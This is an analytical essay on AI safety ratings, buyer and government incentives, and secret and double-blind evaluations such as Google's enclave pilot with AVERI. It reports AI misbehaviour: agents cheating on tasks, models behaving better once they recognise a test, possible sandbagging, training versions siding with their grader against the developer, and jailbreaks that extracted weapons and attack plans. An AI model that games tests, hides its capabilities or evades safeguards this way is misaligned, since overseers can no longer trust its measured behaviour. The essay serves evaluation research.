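The company could pay up to $3.60 more per task for Astra than for Neon and still be better off. Agents may cheat less in the company's ordinary work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, but even at a tenth of these rates, Astra would be worth 36 cents more per task. The company might also overlook the cheating for months, so it can learn something from the published score it might not learn from using the product.

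The same company gains almost nothing from better safeguards against biological weapons. Its staff don't ask for help making such weapons, and an attack would most likely hurt somebody else, so s is tiny. H is also close to zero, because an attacker can keep using Neon after the company switches to Astra. Even a buyer who cares about strangers can protect them by switching only if the lost sale makes Google improve its safeguards.

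A single attempt to get help with biological weapons got past Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and past Neon's 6.2% of the time. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.029)⁵⁰ ≈ 77%

on Astra and 96% on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may resist every attack of one type, and the developer may close the attacker's account. But Neon's score is more than twice as bad as Astra's, and the difference matters much less against a persistent attacker than it seems to.

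Safeguards seem to be strongest against harms that buyers would not suffer themselves, which suggests that buyers are not the main source of pressure on developers. Timm and colleagues report that developers have worked hardest on protections against biological weapons and hacking. According to Davies, jailbreaking a model takes five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers must have had other reasons for these protections, such as conscience, fear of causing a disaster, or pressure from governments. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A company probably has more reason to satisfy officials who can take away its best product for weeks than to avoid a bad grade.

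Market discipline is therefore more likely to reduce cheating by agents than misuse by attackers. It might occasionally help with both. Astra did better than Neon on both tests, so a company that chose Astra to avoid cheating would also have rewarded the stronger weapons safeguards. But good results on one safety measure don't reliably come with good results on another. OpenAI does well on weapons safeguards but has the worst possible rating for teenagers.

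Even parents who want to act on a rating may be unable to. Grok, for instance, does not effectively identify teenagers, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*. A parent can forbid Grok at home, but a child can still lie about their age on another device.

Many people also use a model that someone else chose and paid for, such as the maker of an app. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found that an app inherits the weaknesses of the model it is built on. Attacks got past Anthropic's model 2% of the time and Google's Gemini 62% of the time, and Gemini often answered requests about self-harm with explicit guidance. An app's maker has a reason to choose a safer model if it expects lawsuits or bad publicity. Otherwise it may well choose a cheaper one, and its users may never learn which model they are using.

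### Who else could act on a score

Some businesses say they want safety scores. Artificial Analysis launched its safety index together with a list of AI risks for businesses, which it developed with Nvidia, Microsoft and two dozen supporting organisations. The index covers the harms that concerned these partners most, including weapons and child safety. Companies may therefore care about harm to strangers when it could damage their reputation. But many of the partners sell AI or security products, and they can call a risk important without acting on it.

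Journalists have started telling corporate buyers how to use the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that purchasing teams ask suppliers for independent test results and explanations of any change in their safety promises. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that any buyer has changed supplier.

Governments have a better reason than private buyers to pay for protection against weapons misuse, because the possible victims are their own citizens. For a government, s could be large even when it is close to zero for each company and household. A big government contract could also lead a developer to improve the model for everybody, which would raise H. This is the best argument for FAR.AI's proposal that governments buy only models that meet a minimum standard.

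A government can also publish a test result that buyers can't use. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained plans for attacks on the power grid or attacks with explosives (Gliha and Freeman, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, 2026). Each platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The auditors' public summary names the four platforms but labels their results only A to D, so readers can't tell which platform produced which plan.

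The auditors tested two platforms on one scenario and the other two on a second, and all four failed, so buyers could not have identified the safest one even by matching the results to the names. The companies generally replied that they would keep improving safety, and none had to explain why it had done worse than a competitor.

Insurers could charge poorly rated developers higher premiums. They have reason to when victims can sue and the policy would cover the claim, as it might after a case of self-harm. They have much less reason to reward protection against a catastrophe. Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion in damage, for an expected $10 million a year. If the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $100,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $5 million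 a year to the public but $50,000 to the insurer, so the insurer would not cut the premium by more than that.

Investors also tend to overlook harms their company doesn't have to pay for. They lose money when a court makes the company pay, but the amount can be small relative to the company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers mention a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which is a small sum for a company of Meta's size. Investors would also bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe, because they can't lose more than they invested.

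Retailers can act on behalf of many buyers. Amazon now requires approval to sell AI toys on its site and has removed most unapproved chatbot toys for children, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. Such a rule benefits even parents who have never seen a safety rating. But the rule depends on Amazon's own approval, so it is not evidence that a public rating changed what people buy.

### A study that could isolate the effect of publication

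A tester could measure the effect of publicity by delaying the publication of some scores at random. Suppose it tests 12 developers on eight hazards, which gives 96 scores. It privately tells each developer all of its own results, so that none remains unaware of a dangerous weakness. For each developer, it then randomly picks four hazards, publishes those scores immediately, and publishes the other four a year later.

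Just before the second publication, the tester retests each developer's newest model with fresh items, written by people who have not seen the old ones. The effect of publicity on the failure rate is

(P₂ − P₁) − (U₂ − U₁),

where P is the average failure rate on the hazards with published scores, U is the rate on the others, and 1 and 2 are the first and second tests. If P falls from 12% to 5% and U from 12% to 8%, publicity reduced failures by three percentage points. The other four points came from private warnings, new laws and better engineering, which affected both groups.

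The tester should also run the old items again. If models fail 5% of the new items on the published hazards but only 1% of the old ones, developers probably trained for the questions they knew about. A retest that used only the old items would then overstate the effect of publication.

Even 96 scores might be too few. If the changes in failure rates typically varied by about six points from one score to another, the estimate would have a standard error of

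6 × √(2/48) ≈ 1.2 points.

The study would then have a roughly two in three chance of detecting a true effect of three points, and could easily miss smaller effects.

Developers' behaviour could also make publicity look less effective than it is. A company that knows its other scores will be published in a year may fix those weaknesses too, much as restaurants in Los Angeles probably cleaned up before their city adopted the grading rule. A company might also make a general improvement to its safeguards, which would reduce failures on both groups of hazards.

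Buyers would be easier to study than developers because there are many more of them. A company that sells access to many developers' models could show safety scores to a random sample of its customers and compare their purchases with those of its other customers. It could also show some customers the scores for cheating and others the scores for weapons safeguards. If buyers care mainly about harm to themselves, the cheating scores should affect purchases much more than the weapons scores.

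## Whether a hidden test stays valid, and who checks the tester

A hidden test is useful only if the developer never sees the questions, the model behaves as it would outside the test, and outsiders have good reason to believe the tester. In August 2026 Google and several partners showed that encryption can largely keep the questions from the developer, at least for a small model. Encryption doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, and it gives outsiders no way to check whether the questions are fair.

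### How running a test gives it away

Testers reach most leading models through an API, a connection to the developer's servers, so the developer receives every secret prompt in readable form. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this as a reason testers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and held back the fully hidden part. Leaked items can also be dangerous in themselves, since a test of hacking skills may contain sensitive information about real weaknesses.

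The problem disappears if the tester has its own copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it in private. The US standards agency, NIST, has a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis. But developers of the leading closed models guard their weights closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received such weights so that a test could stay secret.

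Instead, developers usually promise not to look at the test content. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree not to store or analyse the prompts and answers from an outside test without permission. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about outside testing. Anthropic used settings that prevent storage, and OpenAI offered the same on request if technically feasible. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said they did not log or keep test content. The institute found no such disclosures from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

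These promises may well have worked most of the time. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write on Google's behalf that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. But a tester can't confirm that its prompts stayed confidential, and a company could break its promise by accident, for example if a copy of the prompts survived in a system nobody had thought to switch off.

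The risk also builds up as a tester reuses the same items. If each run had a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance that they were still secret after 30 runs would be

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%.

A tester that covered ten developers and tested each of them three times would already have made 30 runs.

Testers can look for leaks afterwards. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents treat people differently by race and gender, includes a canary, a distinctive marker hidden in the test. A model that reproduces the marker was probably trained on the file. But a canary can't undo a leak, and it would miss one if the developer trained on paraphrased questions without the marker.

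### The double-blind test of a Google model

In Google's pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set that no model had ever processed. The design, not just promises, was meant to stop Google from reading the prompts and AVERI from copying the model, so the participants call it a double-blind evaluation.

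The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each chip also contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. Anyone who checks the signed hash can tell whether the enclave is running the software they agreed to. Trask and colleagues describe the intended procedure:

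1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides ask the enclave for its signed hash and compare it with the one they expect.
3. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to make sure their programs work together.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and any marking code, all encrypted. Either side may black out code that contains trade secrets.
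5. Software checks that the blacked-out code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side then reviews the rest of the other's code.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

Google did not want to show AVERI all its code, but AVERI could not safely give its prompts to a program it couldn't read. The check on blacked-out code solves this problem. If the hidden parts only do arithmetic, they can't access the network to leak the prompts.

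The table combines Trask and colleagues' account with MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which covers what happened to the results.

| Who | What they could see | What the design hid from them |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own model, and AVERI's confidential report | The prompts and the model's answers |
| AVERI | The prompts and the answers | The model's weights and part of Google's code |
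| The public | A description of the method | The prompts, the answers and any score |

### What AVERI still had to take on trust

An enclave protects its users unless the owner of the computers and the makers of the chips work together against them. That is fairly reassuring when the owner has no stake in the test, but here Google owned the computers, had built the model, and ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's report on its software. Running the enclave on another company's computers would reduce this conflict of interest, but Google would have to agree to send its model there.

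The pilot also fell short of the intended procedure. Making Gemini run entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code or have software check it. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy to confirm that Google was running that version, because Google uses private signing keys in each build. The pilot made it much harder for Google to read the prompts, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

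AVERI would also need to confirm that customers get the model it tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could test one version and sell another, and suggest giving each version an identification number that reveals nothing else about it. A tester could also send the same harmless questions to the tested model and the public one and compare the answers.

The encryption is supposed to add less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues took that figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes one of the chips, and do not report measuring it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing power.

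The test was small, using one graphics chip and one of Google's cheapest models, which was already more than a year old. The most capable models need many such chips working together, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. They do not say how many prompts AVERI used. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is good evidence that the method can work on a commercial model, but the public learned nothing from it about whether Gemini is safe.

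It was still a clear advance on 2024, when Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried out an earlier version of the system. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, describes how that trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public test data, so neither side had any secrets at risk. In 2026 both the model and the prompts were secret. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the Google model, using its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Governments may become the main users of the method, since it would let them test a model's hacking skills without showing the developer classified material.

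### When the model recognises the test

Encryption hid AVERI's prompts from Google, but Gemini still had to process them to answer. A model can still detect that it is being tested from the wording or the setting.

Models are recognising tests more often. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic found that mentions of being tested were more frequent from Mythos than from its predecessors, according to The Information. In December OpenAI reported that its newer models could often recognise tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute warned that methods of monitoring models were advancing too slowly, according to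 AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Testers mostly count how often a model's output mentions being tested, which may differ from how often the model detects a test. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have detected fewer tests, or detected as many and mentioned them less often.

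Noticing a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is fairly direct evidence that it does for some models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes experiments that edited a model's written reasoning. The model behaved covertly more often when the experimenters removed its remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. The remarks clearly influenced the behaviour but did not account for all of it. OpenAI has also acknowledged that awareness of being tested has affected the results of some alignment tests.

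A small experiment in November 2026 suggests that the effect may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

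Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs on a wider set of tests that peralice's group had designed to tempt models into cheating, and almost never in most of the scenarios. Yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, so it may have done well on the purpose-built tests partly because it recognised them. Gray Swan's cheating scores also come from purpose-built scenarios, so they could be too favourable for the same reason, even though Gray Swan keeps its items private.

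If a model recognises a share a of the test items, its measured failure rate will be

a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂,

where f₁ is its failure rate when it recognises a test and f₂ its failure rate when it doesn't. Suppose f₁ is 7%, f₂ is 34% and the model recognises 80% of the items. The tester will measure a failure rate of 12.4%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, it will fail 34% of the time there, nearly three times as often. Hiding the items from the developer lowers a only if the developer would otherwise have trained the model on them and so made them easier to recognise.

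A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* describes this as one way a model could appear less dangerous than it is. A hidden test of hacking skills could then understate the danger even if no questions had leaked.

### When awareness makes a model look worse

Models don't always behave better when tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six succeeded less often in tests than in comparable real use.

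Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the test was for changed them substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model that infers that the tester wants to see persistence may continue despite a warning that it would have followed in real use.

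This might also explain why peralice's added sentence worked on Fable 5.2. The sentence mentioned a test and hinted at its purpose by saying that the benchmark measured behaviour. If models respond to what they think the tester wants, testers can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because awareness could raise some scores and lower others.

Developers have started to warn readers about the limits of test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI expanded this caution six days after publication, and it asks readers to consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. The caution is sensible, but a public rating that reduced the document to one number would omit it.

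### Realistic tests and evidence from real use

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. Inconsistent data or implausible responses from software tools can reveal a test, as AIAIAI.FYI explains, so testers have to get small details right. They can also change parts of the setting to see which ones affect the model. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when it tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment.

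Secrecy makes it a little harder to make test scenarios realistic, because outsiders can't point out which ones look artificial. Realism also brings risks, as the institute found when it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet.

Evidence from real use avoids most of these problems because the tasks come from customers. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its models' safety test results and their behavior in real use, which should show whether the tests predict that behavior. A large gap would be a reason to redesign the test, even if nobody had seen its items.

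But real use reveals little about rare disasters. If a company finds no failures in 3,000 comparable cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 1,000 failures. Few customers ask for help with biological weapons, and those who do have reason to disguise it. The developer also holds the records, which contain customers' private information, so outsiders would usually need confidential access to study them.

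Evaluators can also examine how a model behaved before its training finished. Apollo Research argues that a model may misbehave openly partway through training and then learn to hide it, so a test of the finished model would come too late. Apollo wants third parties to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. MINT Research describes an experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario, an early version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. These figures show that behaviour can change a great deal during training, but they don't describe the o3 that customers used, because the researchers had given these versions special extra training for the experiment.

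An evaluator whose own test is unsatisfactory can sometimes still reach a conclusion by combining several kinds of evidence. METR (2026) did not consider its figures for how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete to be robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks, based partly on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. But OpenAI supplied those scores, so the conclusion was less independent than it might look.

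### How a secret test can favour one company

A tester can unintentionally favour one model, even without leaking anything. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two equally good models, A and B, that can each solve half of a large set of tasks. If the tester uses only tasks that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero.

A milder bias affected Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any new model. A safety tester could make the same mistake by collecting jailbreaks that work on one company's model and using them to compare every company. Outsiders could spot this bias only if they could see the questions.

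Payment can also encourage deliberate favouritism. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's independence. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind paid outside evaluators for their time, and that DeepMind's own staff then rated how severe the findings were and wrote the reports. OpenAI made the final decision about which material from outside evaluations to include in its system cards.

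FAR.AI ranks developers' safeguards and also sells consulting to companies that build frontier models. Charging them is reasonable, since otherwise a charity would be subsidising very rich companies. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says it has "strict independence safeguards". But a company that receives a low ranking could still buy its consulting elsewhere.

An evaluator has a financial reason to soften a bad finding when

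d × K < L,

where L is the business it would lose by reporting the finding in full, K is what the damage to its reputation would cost if people learned that it had softened the finding, and d is the chance that they would learn. If a contract is worth $500,000 and a scandal would cost $5 million, softening the finding pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Secrecy lowers d because nobody else can rerun the test. The same payment is therefore more worrying when the test is secret than when it is public. Many evaluators care about more than money, of course, but readers can't see their motives either.

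Industry can also influence a test by helping to write it. AILuminate depends on sponsors, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists people from Amazon and Anthropic in its working group. They know a lot about how models fail, but they also have a say in the rules for grading their employers' products. AVERI belongs to the same working group. The public account of the double-blind pilot also comes from its participants, and half of the account's 30 authors are affiliated with Google. The participants were candid about the pilot's weaknesses, but no outsider has published a check of how well the pilot hid the prompts.

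OpenAI's initially undisclosed funding of FrontierMath shows why such connections need to be public from the start. OpenAI may well have kept its promise not to train on the problems, but people who saw o3's score had no reason to ask whether it had. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now says that the group made the test in partnership with OpenAI, and that most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, with some from large AI companies such as Google.

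### Paying for tests without buying the result

AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, and it took no payment for testing Gemini. Like METR, it does accept free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. That is a smaller conflict of interest than a consulting fee, though an evaluator might struggle to work without the free access.

Testers find it harder to refuse developers' money as the law requires more testing. Starting in 2028, Illinois requires annual audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and somebody has to pay for them. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested that the industry could pool its money, or that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. If a regulator assigned the auditor, a developer could not reward a lenient one with more work, so L in the inequality would fall to nearly zero.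 This seems better than asking auditors to be honest, though they would still need protection from developers that might offer them other business or hire their staff.

### Checking a test without publishing it

A third party can inspect a secret test under a confidentiality agreement, and it doesn't have to read every question. If 16% of the tasks were seriously flawed, as in SWE-bench Verified, an auditor who read 20 at random would pick at least one flawed task with a probability of

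1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%.

The auditor would need enough skill to recognise the flaw, but almost any tester can afford a careful review of 20 questions. The auditor should also examine how the tester chose the questions, because the sample could favour one company even if each question is good.

Morla and colleagues publish a cryptographic commitment to their hidden items, which lets a third party audit that part of the test without seeing it. Neither this commitment nor the hash that Cruz and Aji propose can show whether the questions are good.

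Developers' own secret tests need auditing too, since they often matter more to a release than any public benchmark. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a plan for its staff to spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce will report to both the company and the public. The review could be more useful than another score for one model, because a fault in an internal test may affect every model that OpenAI assesses with it.

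Wohnig and colleagues want testers to reveal a random sample of their questions, which could be small. If AILuminate released 100 of its 12,000 official prompts, it would reveal less than 1% of the test, and outsiders could see whether the questions were realistic and clearly worded. The sample has to be random because a tester who picked the questions would be tempted to show its best ones. For tests about weapons, even a few examples may be too dangerous to publish.

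Another check is to compare results from several independent testers who use separate questions and don't share graders or funders. AVERI and Singapore's institute tested the same Gemini model with different private prompts, but they didn't publish the scores needed for this comparison.

Whoever runs a secret test should state next to the score who paid for the test, who saw the items and who could have blocked publication. Announcing the terms before testing begins also helps, because journalists and customers will then know to ask about a promised report if it never appears. Transluce, for example, described in advance what it planned to assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under.
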